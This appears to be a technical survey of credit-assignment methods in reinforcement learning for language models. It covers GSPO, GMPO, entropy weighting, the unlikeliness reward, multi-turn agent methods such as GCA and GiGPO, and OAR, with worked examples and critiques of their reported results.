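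Zheng and colleagues are too harsh in calling GRPO's token ratios a misuse of importance sampling on the grounds that each rests on a single sampled token. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) treats the token-level objective as a first-order approximation to the reward of the whole response, which is accurate while the ratios stay near 1. GSPO's ratio is not an exact correction either. If 1,000 tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, the exact weight is the product of those ratios, about 21,000, but GSPO uses 1.01.

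The gain may come more from GSPO's clipping than from its weights. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), a version of GSPO without the weights learned almost exactly as fast as one with them. This is plausible because the ratio used as the weight is usually very close to 1 for a long response. But in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) found that token ratios worked better than a ratio for the whole response or no ratio. They trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on samples from older versions of the policy, and replaced clipping with a penalty for drift. Token ratios may therefore be useful when samples are stale and something else keeps the updates stable.

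*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that using one ratio for the whole response obscures credit for individual tokens. Zheng and colleagues offer GSPO-token, a variant that keeps the shared ratio but gives each token its own advantage, which can then be weighted by entropy. RoVR-GSPO's robust average, described earlier, also modifies the shared ratio.

### GMPO and the power mean

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization*, also use a geometric mean, but clip each token before taking it. Their method, GMPO, allows ratios from $e^{-0.4}=0.67$ to $e^{0.4}=1.49$. For a response with ratios 1, 1, 1 and 10, the methods multiply the four tokens' gradients by these amounts:

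| Method | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1, 1, 1, 0 | −1, −1, −1, −10 |
| GSPO | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.78 for each |
| GMPO | 1.11, 1.11, 1.11, 0 | −1.78 for each |

GMPO keeps the ordinary tokens of a correct response, while GSPO discards them. In a wrong response, both methods spread the effect of an extreme ratio over all the tokens.

With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GMPO averaged 63.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 59.3% for GRPO. The gain was 2.1 points on MATH500 with a larger mixture-of-experts model, and 1.4 points on geometry problems with images. Training on the smaller models used eight updates per batch of 1,024 responses. This setup suits GMPO because the two objectives have the same gradient at the first update, when every ratio is 1, and can differ only in later updates. During training, GMPO's ratios stayed in a narrower range than GRPO's,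 even though its clipping limits were wider.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning*, argue that the geometric mean suppresses rare, valuable signals early in training. Their method, APMPO, moves between the two kinds of mean:

$$J_i = \text{sign}(A_i)\left[\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t |\rho_{i,t}A_i|^{\,m}\right]^{1/m}, \qquad m = e^{-\gamma\bar{R}}$$

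Here $\bar{R}$ is the batch's average reward and $\gamma$ is a constant. The formula omits clipping. It gives the arithmetic mean at $m=1$ and the geometric mean as $m$ approaches 0. With $\gamma=1$, an average reward of 0.69 gives $m=0.5$. In the wrong response from the table, each ordinary token then gets −1.54 and the extreme one gets −4.87.

This formula does not fit Huang and colleagues' claim that one low reward can sharply reduce GMPO's mean over several reasoning paths. Both methods average over the tokens of one response, which all share the same advantage. The exponent changes only how much a token's ratio counts, so it cannot amplify a rare success relative to other responses when the ratios are 1.

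APMPO also raises the upper clipping limit as the ratio of the batch's mean reward to its standard deviation grows. With rewards of 0 or 1, this ratio is $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the batch's success rate. The limit is therefore tightest when successes are rare, which works against the aim of amplifying them.

Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was:

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | GMPO | APMPO |
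|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 29.4 | 31.5 | 30.7 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 37.1 | 39.6 | 39.0 | 41.7 |

The improvement over GMPO is consistent but small in absolute terms. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the difference was one problem on AIME 2024 and zero on AIME 2025.

TACO provides stronger evidence that damping discards useful signal. Setting flagged tokens' positive credit to zero gave 29.1%, compared with 31.7% for reducing it, and flagging more tokens, with $\alpha=0.1$, hurt accuracy early in training. Reduced credit still lets a useful rare token become more likely until it is no longer flagged. If its positive credit is set to zero, its probability can rise only through updates to other tokens.

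### Correct responses the model rarely gives

A whole response can also be improbable. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GRPO raised the share of theorems solved within 16 attempts, but given hundreds of attempts, the trained model solved fewer than the original. Among the correct proofs sampled in training, GRPO usually raised the probability of the likely ones but almost never that of the least likely.

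This is consistent with the finding that improbable tokens dominate updates, because a rare response causes a large update when it is sampled but is seldom sampled. On average, the update to a response's raw score is proportional to its probability, so the score of a correct proof with probability 0.2 rises 100 times as much as that of one with probability 0.002. He et al. suspect a different cause, a bias in the optimizer.

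Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, ranks a group's responses from most likely (rank 0) to least likely and reduces the reward of likely successes:

$$R'_i = R_i\left(1-0.25\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

In the running example of eight responses, suppose the two correct ones have ranks 0 and 6. Their rewards become 0.75 and 0.94, and their advantages change from +1.73 each to +1.46 and +1.97.

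According to He and colleagues, correctness still determines the direction of each update, but this fails on easy problems. If 31 of 32 proofs are correct and the wrong one has the lowest probability, the 12 correct proofs with the highest probability fall below the group's mean and get negative advantages. Because the ranking favours less probable proofs, it also favours long ones, since every extra token lowers a proof's total probability.

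In one pass over 9,600 training theorems, sampling 32 proofs of each, the models solved the following numbers at least once:

| Method | Updates per batch | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 7,860 |
| GRPO, stronger drift penalty | 2 | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward, stronger drift penalty | 1 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, stronger drift penalty | 2 | 8,065 |

The unlikeliness reward added 57 theorems when both methods used two updates, which is the comparison where only the reward differs. Repeated updates also help without this reward, because likely proofs reach the clipping limit first and the later updates then act on the unlikely ones. However, repeating updates makes training slower. On held-out theorems, the unlikeliness reward raised the success rate with many attempts and slightly lowered it with one or two.

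Lean's checker accepts only valid proofs. With a less reliable checker, an unusual response that passes may be wrong, and this reward would reinforce it more strongly than an ordinary correct answer.

### Overlong and truncated responses

DAPO's length penalty adds the following to the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384-|y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & |y| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

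A correct response of 18,432 tokens gets a penalty of −0.5 and a total reward of 0.5. If it is one of two correct responses in a group of eight, and the other seven responses are shorter than 16,384 tokens, its advantage is +1.38 and the other correct response's advantage is +2.03.

Even a tiny length penalty can produce a large negative advantage if a trainer adds it to GRPO without DAPO's filter, which removes groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. Suppose all eight responses are correct and one has 16,425 tokens, for a penalty of just 0.01. Normalisation then gives the long response an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38.

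The penalty also pulls against methods that lengthen responses, including CreditFilter, the 80/20 mask and, through its ranking, the unlikeliness reward.

### When entropy weights meet limits on rare tokens

Entropy weights strengthen updates at uncertain positions, where the sampled token usually has a modest probability and already gets a large update. Before any weighting, a token with probability 0.4 gets an update 30 times as large as one with probability 0.98. If these tokens are at entropy ranks 0.05 and 0.5 in a correct response, CreditFilter raises the ratio to about 210, while Advantage Reweighting at $\alpha=0.3$ lowers it from 30 to 25. Applied after HAPO, Advantage Reweighting would cut the uncertain token's advantage from +1.91 to +1.57, below the +1.73 that GRPO gives it.

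STAPO and TACO conflict less with entropy weighting, because they mostly restrain rare tokens at confident positions, where entropy weights are already low. But STAPO's entropy threshold applies only among rare tokens and removes three quarters of them, so some of the removed tokens may be at positions that the 80/20 mask would keep. This might help explain why entropy still grew out of control with the 80/20 mask in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

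TACO conflicts more directly with the unlikeliness reward. Suppose an unusual proof begins with a token of probability 0.001 at the uncertain position. The unlikeliness reward might raise its advantage from +1.73 to +1.97, but TACO's weight of 0.42 would then reduce it to +0.83.

The experiments mostly compare these methods instead of combining them. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Lou and colleagues obtained these averages over eight benchmarks:

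| Method | What it changes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 28.6% |
| 80/20 mask | Keeps only uncertain positions | 28.7% |
| GTPO | Rewards tokens by entropy | 28.8% |
| STAPO | Removes rare tokens at confident positions | 29.3% |
| Advantage Reweighting | Reduces improbable tokens everywhere | 29.6% |
| TACO | Reduces surprising tokens in correct responses | 31.8% |

The methods that restrain improbable tokens did better here, but the 80/20 mask had shown its largest gains on much bigger models. Liu and colleagues also tested the mask at 14 billion parameters, where it averaged 64.5% with the tail cut off, compared with 67.8% for STAPO.

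None of these comparisons includes an entropy-weighted method with an added limit on rare tokens. *HISPO* (2026) comes closer for importance ratios, since it uses entropy to divide a response into segments, while GSPO treats the response as one unit. For token credit, CreditFilter and TACO are in theory the most compatible pair. CreditFilter would set the weight of each position, and TACO would reduce the credit of a token that is surprising even for that position.

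## Tasks with many turns and one final score

In each turn, an agent writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a search engine, and reads the result. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, one attempt can take 50 turns and over 20,000 tokens, and the agent receives a score only at the end.

The model does not write the tool outputs, so training normally leaves them out of the policy gradient. Including them would teach the model to imitate search results. Tool results can also be random. Suppose an agent has a 25% chance of success, and its next query is equally likely to raise that to 60% or lower it to 10%. The query should get credit for the average change, a gain of 10 percentage points, whichever result comes back.

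Credit assignment now has two levels. A method first gives each turn an advantage and can then divide it among the turn's tokens. Most of the methods below stop at the first level.

To compare them, take the question "In what year did the architect of the Sydney Opera House win the Pritzker Prize?" The answer is 2003. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and one of the failures goes as follows:

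1. The model searches for the architect and finds Jørn Utzon.
2. It searches for Utzon's prize, and a passage gives the year 2003.
3. It searches for honours given to the building and reads that it became a World Heritage Site in 2007.
4. It answers "2007".

The first two turns were useful, the third was a distraction and the fourth was the mistake, but GRPO gives all four the same advantage of −0.58.

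### Entropy-Modulated Policy Gradients

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, scale each turn's advantage by the model's confidence. Their method, Entropy-Modulated Policy Gradients (EMPG), averages the token entropy over a turn and rescales the averages so that the lowest in the batch is 0 and the highest is 1. With $h_t$ for the result, the advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i\,\frac{e^{-kh_t}}{\text{mean}(e^{-kh})} + \zeta e^{-k'h_{t+1}}$$

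where $k$, $k'$ and $\zeta$ are constants and the mean covers all turns in the batch. The first term strengthens the updates of confident turns. The second, which Wang and colleagues call the future clarity bonus, rewards a turn if the model is confident in the next one. EMPG then subtracts the batch average.

The scaling is used because confident choices get small gradients. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of the gradient with respect to the raw scores is $1-\sum_v p_v^2$, which is 0.04 at the nearly certain position from the earlier examples and 0.70 at the uncertain one. They argue that the model therefore learns too slowly from correct, confident steps, while uncertain steps add noise.

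The same expression is CreditFilter's fork probability, which Zhao and colleagues used to justify giving uncertain tokens more weight. A small gradient at a confident position is not necessarily an error, since a token with probability 0.98 has little room to rise. EMPG also scales correct and wrong attempts alike, so it slows learning at uncertain turns on average, whereas HAPO speeds up learning at uncertain tokens. The two approaches could still be compatible, because an average over a long turn reveals little about any single token in it.

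Suppose the rescaled entropies of the four turns in the failed search are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2. With $k=1$ and a batch mean of 0.7, their weights are 1.29, 1.06, 0.64 and 1.17. The correct first search therefore gets the most blame, and the distracting third search gets the least. The clarity bonus makes this worse. It is largest for the third turn, because a confident answer followed, and smallest for the second, which found the evidence.

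The bonus also doesn't depend on the outcome. In a group whose attempts all get the same score, the first term is zero but the bonus remains, so the update favours turns that lead to confidence, whether the answer is right or wrong. DAPO's filter avoids this by removing such groups.

Wang and colleagues tested EMPG on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. The table gives success rates averaged over three seeds, before and after adding EMPG:

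| Model and base method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 65.6 → 73.7 | 58.2 → 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, DAPO | 80.8 → 88.1 | 73.2 → 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 74.8 → 78.5 | 65.6 → 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DAPO | 90.0 → 91.6 | 79.6 → 82.7 |

All eight results improved, but the largest gain depends on a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues built on code from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, GRPO with the smaller model reached 72.8% on ALFWorld, less than a point below EMPG's 73.7%.

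On search tasks with a 32-billion-parameter model, EMPG raised DAPO's average score over five datasets from 62.0% to 65.3%. Scaling alone raised it to 63.7%, and the bonus alone raised it to 64.2%. After step 240, the model's drift from its starting point became erratic under DAPO but stayed steady under EMPG.

### Entropy before and after a tool call

The change in entropy across a tool call may be more informative than its level. In *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the average token entropy of the reasoning just before and after each call, and had another language model judge whether the call was useful. With Qwen3-8B, entropy fell by 0.025 on average after useful calls and rose by 0.019 after poor ones. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern overall, though on search questions its entropy rose slightly even after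 useful calls.

Their method, TEPO, turns this into two alternative rewards. Both start from F1, a score between 0 and 1 for the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one:

$$R_{\text{sparse}} = \text{F1}\cdot\frac{m}{n}, \qquad R_{\text{dense},k} = \text{F1}\cdot(1+\alpha I_k)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tool calls in the attempt, and $m$ is the number of those calls after which entropy fell. $I_k$ is 1 if entropy fell after call $k$ and 0 otherwise. The sparse reward gives one advantage to the whole attempt. The dense version standardises the rewards of all calls made for the same question and assigns each call's standardised reward to the reasoning before it.

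A correct attempt with four calls, three of which lower entropy, gets a sparse reward of 0.75. A correct attempt with no calls gets 1, so the sparse reward favours answering from memory. A correct attempt whose only call raises entropy gets 0, the same as a failure.

Neither reward distinguishes between the turns of the failed search. The answer "2007" has an F1 of 0, so every call gets zero regardless of how the entropy changed. The dense reward can tell calls apart only when the final answer is at least partly right.

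Li and colleagues report that the sparse reward cut tool calls by 72% and the dense one improved performance by 22%. The 72% figure is actually how many more calls the baselines made than TEPO, averaged over two models. The reduction was 35% with Qwen2.5-7B and 48% with Llama-3.1-8B, and these baselines include the untrained model. The 22% is a relative gain over the same baselines. A comparison with GRPO alone is more useful:

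| Model and reward | Accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 38.9% | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sparse | 37.8% | 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, dense | 42.4% | 3.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 36.4% | 2.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sparse | 36.4% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, dense | 39.0% | 3.60 |

The sparse reward reduced the number of calls by about a sixth with little or no loss of accuracy. The dense reward added 2.6 to 3.5 points but used about twice as many calls. With Qwen, the whole gain came from AIME problems, and average accuracy on the three search datasets did not change.

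Training on this signal also made it less informative. On harder search tasks, entropy fell by 0.04 after poor calls in the model trained with the sparse reward, which is more than it fell after useful calls in the original model. The share of calls judged useful rose only from 14.0% to 16.4% with the sparse reward and to 18.5% with the dense reward.

### Separating the search from the answer

*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the correct answer to identify which part of a search attempt failed. The paper first shows the effect of uniform credit in Search-R1, a common recipe for training search agents. Search-R1 raised accuracy on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions, from 12% to 28%. But the share of correct answers that appeared in the retrieved text fell from 84% to 43%, so the model was increasingly answering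 from memory.

GRPO can cause this because it rewards finding evidence only when that raises accuracy. Suppose four of the eight attempts find a passage containing the answer, four do not, and one attempt in each half is correct. The advantages of the four that found the passage add up to $1.73 - 3\times0.58 = 0$. If both correct attempts had found it, the sum would be +2.31. A sum of zero is fair if only accuracy counts and the model never learns to use evidence better. Liu and colleagues want to reward good searches before the model learns to use the evidence better.

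Their method, Grounded Credit Assignment (GCA), looks for the first search result that contains the correct answer. It treats searches up to that point as valid and later ones as redundant, then adjusts each token's advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + 0.2\,|A_i|\,r\,c_{i,t}$$

The coefficient $r$ depends on the type of turn. In an attempt that finds the evidence but answers wrongly, $r$ is +0.5 for valid searches, −0.2 for redundant ones and −1 for the answer. The token weight $c_{i,t}$ is at most 0.5, so the advantage never changes by more than 10%. In the failed search, GCA penalizes turns 1 and 2 less and turns 3 and 4 more, with the largest increase on turn 4.

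GCA raised average exact-match accuracy over seven question sets from 37.4% to 43.1% with Qwen2.5-3B, and from 46.3% to 52.6% with a 30-billion-parameter model. With the smaller model, the share of attempts that found the answer in a search result rose from 46% to 65%, but accuracy after finding it stayed at 66%. The improvement therefore came with more successful searching, with little sign that the model learned to use evidence better.

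These gains are large for such a small correction, and the sensitivity tests suggest considerable noise. Halving every $r$ gave a score of 41.2% and halving the factor of 0.2 gave 43.7%, although the two changes have the same effect in the formula. Liu and colleagues report variation between seeds only for GCA, not for Search-R1.

GCA can also misclassify a search because it only checks for matching text. If the first passage about the Opera House happened to mention 2003 for another reason, GCA would label turn 2 redundant and assign it more blame. The same could happen with the 9.6% of training questions whose answer is just a number. For the 3.2% that are yes-or-no questions, GCA can miss the supporting passage, which rarely contains the word "yes" or "no".

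### What entropy misses

Within each turn, GCA's token weight combines entropy with a second signal, the margin:

$$\delta_t = \log p_t - \log \bar{p}_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the sampled token and $\bar{p}_t$ is the average probability of its three most likely alternatives. After "12 × 15 =", the model is nearly certain of the next token, so entropy is only 0.11, but sampling "170" at a probability of 0.01 gives a margin of −3.5. If the model picks the most likely of many similar words, entropy is high but the margin is positive.

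Liu and colleagues measured both signals in the final answers of attempts that had found the evidence but still failed. After 900 steps of Search-R1 training, 16.2% of tokens had high entropy (more than half the maximum for 32 options) and 19.9% had a negative margin, meaning the model chose them over stronger alternatives. About 5% had both, compared with the 3.2% expected if the signals were unrelated, so the two are only weakly linked. A filter based on this entropy threshold would miss about three quarters of the tokens with a negative margin.

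Entropy alone therefore does not fully measure uncertainty about what the model actually wrote. The overlap does not show which signal better identifies tokens that affect the outcome, and Liu and colleagues did not test either signal by itself. In the GCA experiment, choosing the right turn mattered more than choosing tokens within it. Replacing the token weights with a constant for each type of turn kept 82% of GCA's accuracy gain, while merging valid and redundant searches kept only 52%.

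### GiGPO: comparing actions from the same state

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), from Feng and colleagues, compares actions that different attempts took in the same state, such as on the same web page. It groups every occurrence of a state, standardises the later rewards within each group, and adds the resulting turn-level advantage to GRPO's advantage. A discount, typically 0.95 per turn, gives more credit to actions closer to success.

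GiGPO differs from GRPO only when states repeat exactly. In ALFWorld, over 65% of states repeated, and the extra calculations took about half a second of a 363-second iteration. With Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO raised success from 77.6% to 90.8% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 72.8% on WebShop. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it reached 75.2% on WebShop.

Comparing actions taken from the same state can still give positive credit to a mistake. Suppose one shopper opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and buys it, while another clicks "next page" and fails. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages at the results page are +0.25 for opening the wrong product, +0.35 for opening the right one and −0.60 for clicking "next page". The ranking is sensible, but the wrong click gets positive credit because the shopper went on to buy the right product.

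In the failed search, all eight attempts share the starting state. If no later state repeats, only turn 1 gets a second penalty, even though the search in that turn was good.

### HCAPO: asking the model in hindsight

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, need only the final outcome and an extra pass through the model, which takes 8.3% of training time. Their method, HCAPO, shows the model the successful outcome and recalculates the probability of each action it took. Actions that look more likely than the attempt's average get more credit:

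$$\rho_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\text{mean}_k\,\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)},\,0.8,\,1.2\right), \qquad Q_t = \rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t}R$$

Here $\pi_{\text{hind}}$ is the fifth root of the action's average token probability in hindsight, $T$ is the number of turns and $R$ is the final reward. HCAPO standardises $Q_t$ within the group and adds it to GRPO's advantage.

With Qwen2.5-7B, HCAPO reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop. Tan and colleagues report that it averaged 48.3% on seven sets of search questions, compared with 47.2% for GiGPO. But HCAPO's seven individual scores average 47.3%, which is almost the same as GiGPO's average.

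HCAPO's ratio can favour routine actions because it does not compare an action's probability with and without hindsight. For example, if a routine action has a probability of 0.9 with or without hindsight, and hindsight raises a key action's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the ratio is 1.04 for the routine action and 0.96 for the key one. Tan and colleagues also found that the model undervalues early preparation, such as walking to a room. Averaging each turn's value with the next turn's raised the larger model's success rate on ALFWorld to 96.9%, but the smaller model's rose only from 87.0% to 87.2%.

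For a failed attempt, $R$ is 0, so $Q_t$ is 0 at every turn. Hindsight therefore provides no way to distinguish the four turns of the failed search.

### VICT: tracing the final check

Many final scores come from a program that checks several facts, such as the product's category, options and price on WebShop. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces each fact back to the actions that established, revealed, finalised or violated it. It finds a small set of facts that decided the score and adds a limited correction to the advantages of the actions linked to them. If it finds no reliable link, it leaves GRPO's advantage unchanged.

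VICT requires the environment to log the relevant changes and a developer to expose the parts of the check. This took 118 to 238 lines of code and 6.5 to 11.5 hours per environment. With Qwen2.5-7B, VICT reached 93.7% on ALFWorld and 83.6% on WebShop. A placebo version with randomly reassigned links reached only 79.4% and 67.3%, close to GRPO's scores. This is good evidence that the placement of credit caused much of the gain. Few of the other experiments test this so directly.

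A link shows that an action was involved in a checked fact, but the log alone cannot show that the action was necessary, so redundant actions can get credit. VICT also depends on what the check covers. In the search task, the program checks only whether the answer is 2003, so VICT would add blame to turn 4 but would not protect the two useful searches.

### Comparing the blame and the results

The table shows the result of applying each method to the failed search, assuming that both correct attempts get the same reward and take four turns. The EMPG result leaves out the clarity bonus and final centring, and the GCA result uses the largest possible token weight.

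| Method | Turn 1, finds Utzon | Turn 2, finds 2003 | Turn 3, distraction | Turn 4, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, TEPO (sparse) | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| EMPG | −0.75 | −0.61 | −0.37 | −0.68 |
| GCA | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.59 | −0.64 |
| GiGPO | −1.15 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| HCAPO | about −1.15 | about −1.15 | about −1.15 | about −1.15 |
| VICT | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | below −0.58 |

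Only GCA ranks the turns as a careful reader might, because it has access to the correct answer and checks the search results for it.

The reported gains of GiGPO and HCAPO over GRPO need similar caution, because neither paper compares its method with DAPO. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, DAPO reached 90.0% on ALFWorld and 79.6% on WebShop without any turn-level credit. These results are close to those of GiGPO and HCAPO on ALFWorld and better than both on WebShop. DAPO's filter may explain much of this, because it replaces groups that give zero gradients, and nearly half of GRPO's gradients on ALFWorld were zero in Chen and colleagues' runs. However, replacing those groups also takes extra samples.

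## Testing whether credit reaches the tokens that matter

A paper on token-level credit usually claims that its token weights raise benchmark scores and that they do so by giving credit to the tokens that mattered. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second, because new weights can also change the size of the updates, the model's entropy, the length of its responses or the balance between correct and wrong responses, and any of these can affect scores.

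Testing the second claim requires measuring how much individual tokens affect the answer, and a training run that changes only how weight is distributed across tokens. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the measurement and a close approximation to the training run.

### OAR: masking a token and watching the answer

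Their method, OAR, weights a token by how much the model's final answer depends on it. The more accurate version, OAR-P, replaces one token of a finished response with a padding marker, leaves the other tokens in place and recomputes the model's probabilities for the answer. The token's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$I_t = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{P^{(t)}(v)}$$

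Here $P$ is the model's prediction from the original text and $P^{(t)}$ is its prediction with token $t$ masked. Suppose the model gives the answer "200" a probability of 0.9 with the original text and 0.5 with token $t$ masked, and the remaining probability goes to one other answer in both cases. The importance of token $t$ is then 0.37. If masking the token doesn't change the prediction, its importance is zero.

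OAR-P needs a pass through the model for every token. OAR-G approximates it with a single backward pass. It adds small random noise to the numerical representations of all the tokens, then calculates a gradient that measures how sensitive the answer is to each token. When the noise is small, this gradient is proportional to the noise, so a token's score is partly random and only its typical size reflects the token's influence.

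Both versions rescale the importances within a response to scores $s_t$ between 0 and 1, then apply

$$\omega_t = \begin{cases} s_t/\tau & s_t < \tau \\ 1+\beta\,\dfrac{s_t-\tau}{1-\tau} & s_t \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

and divide by the average so that the weights in each response average 1. The main runs boost the top 60% of tokens and use $\beta=2$. Suppose the threshold $\tau$ falls at a score of 0.4. Tokens scoring 0.1 and 0.9 then get 0.25 and 2.67, or 0.21 and 2.22 if the average is 1.2. In the running example of two correct responses out of eight, the advantages become +0.36 and +3.85 in a correct response, and −0.12 and −1.28 in a wrong one. This is a far stronger redistribution than HAPO's 10%.

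### The replacement test

To check these scores, Li and colleagues went through correct responses from Qwen2.5-7B token by token. They replaced a token with the model's second most likely token, had the model finish the response by always taking the most likely next token, and graded the result. If the answer became wrong, they labelled the original token causal.

They then counted how many causal tokens appeared near the top of each ranking across 500 responses. At every cutoff, both versions of OAR placed substantially more of these tokens near the top than entropy did, and OAR-P placed the most.

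However, the test puts entropy at a disadvantage. After "12 × 15 =", the model might give "180" a probability of 0.98 and its second choice 0.01. Forcing the second choice will often ruin the answer, so the test labels "180" causal, although the model rarely goes wrong there. In terms of the forking value, the test measures the consequence of a fork but ignores its probability, which is the part entropy tracks. The result shows that entropy is a poor guide to which tokens an answer depends on, but not that training should concentrate on those tokens, since training can barely raise the probability of a correct token already at 0.98.

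Some labels may also be wrong. If the original responses were sampled randomly, as in training, the most likely continuation could fail even after the original token. Generating that continuation without replacing the token would show how often this happens. The test also covers only correct responses, so it can't show which tokens of a failed response to penalise.

OAR-P can give a mistake too little blame because it keeps the text after the masked token. In the wrong response "12 × 15 = 170; 170 + 20 = 190", the mistake is the multiplication. But with the first "170" masked, the model can still read "190" and will probably still give it as the answer. The multiplication then gets little blame, and the correct addition gets most of it. The replacement test avoids this problem by rewriting the later text. OAR-P's good results on that test suggest that the problem is limited in correct responses,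 but they don't show how well OAR-P works on wrong ones.

### Training with random weights

Li and colleagues trained three models on DAPO's problem set, with eight responses per prompt and a limit of 1,024 tokens. One control run multiplied each token's advantage by a random number between 0 and 1. The entropy run used the capped bonus from Cheng and colleagues. The average scores were:

| Token weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
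|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Entropy bonus | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

For the two larger models, these averages mix pass@1 on five benchmarks with pass@32 on three of them. On pass@1 alone, Qwen2.5-7B scores 49.8 with GRPO, 51.1 with the entropy bonus and 51.9 with OAR-P.

Random weights should perform like uniform ones. Let $g_t$ be the gradient direction for token $t$ and $w_t$ its random weight. Because the weights don't depend on the text or the score, the average update over all possible draws is

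$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t w_t A\,g_t\right] = \mathbb{E}[w]\sum_t A\,g_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t A\,g_t$$

On average, random weights give an update in the same direction as uniform weights, and the Adam optimizer largely cancels the factor of one half. Clipping doesn't change this, because a positive weight multiplies both terms inside the minimum equally. The random weights only add noise, which is small when an update averages over many thousands of tokens.

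The control therefore rules out the idea that uneven weighting helps regardless of which tokens get more weight. It also gives a rough measure of how much single runs vary, because the true gap between random and uniform weights should be about zero. The measured gaps are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.0 points. OAR-P's gains over GRPO are 2.4, 2.2 and 1.9 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain them.

OAR-P's lead over the entropy bonus is smaller, at 0.8 to 1.6 points, and the two methods differ in how they change the advantage as well as in their signal. The bonus adds to the advantage, while OAR multiplies it by weights that average 1. Using entropy in OAR's weighting formula would have compared the signals alone.

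The random weights also have a different spread from OAR's. Shuffling OAR's weights among the tokens of each response would preserve the spread and the average, and change only which token gets which weight.

Another experiment suggests that runs can vary much more than the random control implies. Li and colleagues changed the threshold in OAR-G, which changes how unequal the weights can be:

| Setting | Weights before rescaling | MATH500 |
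|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 75.8% |
| Boost only ($\tau=0$) | 1 to 3 | 61.3% |
| $\tau=0.3$ | 0 to 3 | 78.1% |
| $\tau=0.7$ | 0 to 3 | 74.2% |
| Suppress only ($\tau=1$) | 0 to 1 | 70.1% |

The boost-only run became unstable, although its weights were closest to uniform. In that run, no token could have more than three times the weight of another, while the other settings allow weights near zero. If the run used the usual rescaling, it is hard to explain why it did much worse than both uniform weights and more extreme ones. OAR-G also scored below GRPO at $\tau=0.7$, so the gain depends on both the threshold and the importance scores.

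In the update phase, which excludes sampling, OAR-G took 1.4 times as long per token as GRPO, and OAR-P took 4.2 times as long. Masking the tokens one at a time instead of in a batch would have taken 18.7 times as long. The comparison doesn't show what GRPO would have achieved with the same extra computing time.

### Continuations from each position

Letting the model continue from several points in a response measures credit more directly, because the later text can change. VinePPO, a 2025 method, uses such continuations in place of PPO's learned value function. As Zhang describes it, the model writes $K$ continuations from the text $h_t$ before a token, and their average reward estimates the chance of success:

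$$V(h_t) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k$$

Zhang writes the token's advantage as the final reward minus this estimate. In the example from the first section, a correct first line raised the chance of success from 25% to 40%, and an error in the second line lowered it to zero. Zhang's formula gives the first line an advantage of −0.25 and the second −0.40. Subtracting each estimate from the next one instead gives +0.15 and −0.40. Both rules are right on average over many responses, but only the subtraction of successive estimates credits the correct line in this response.

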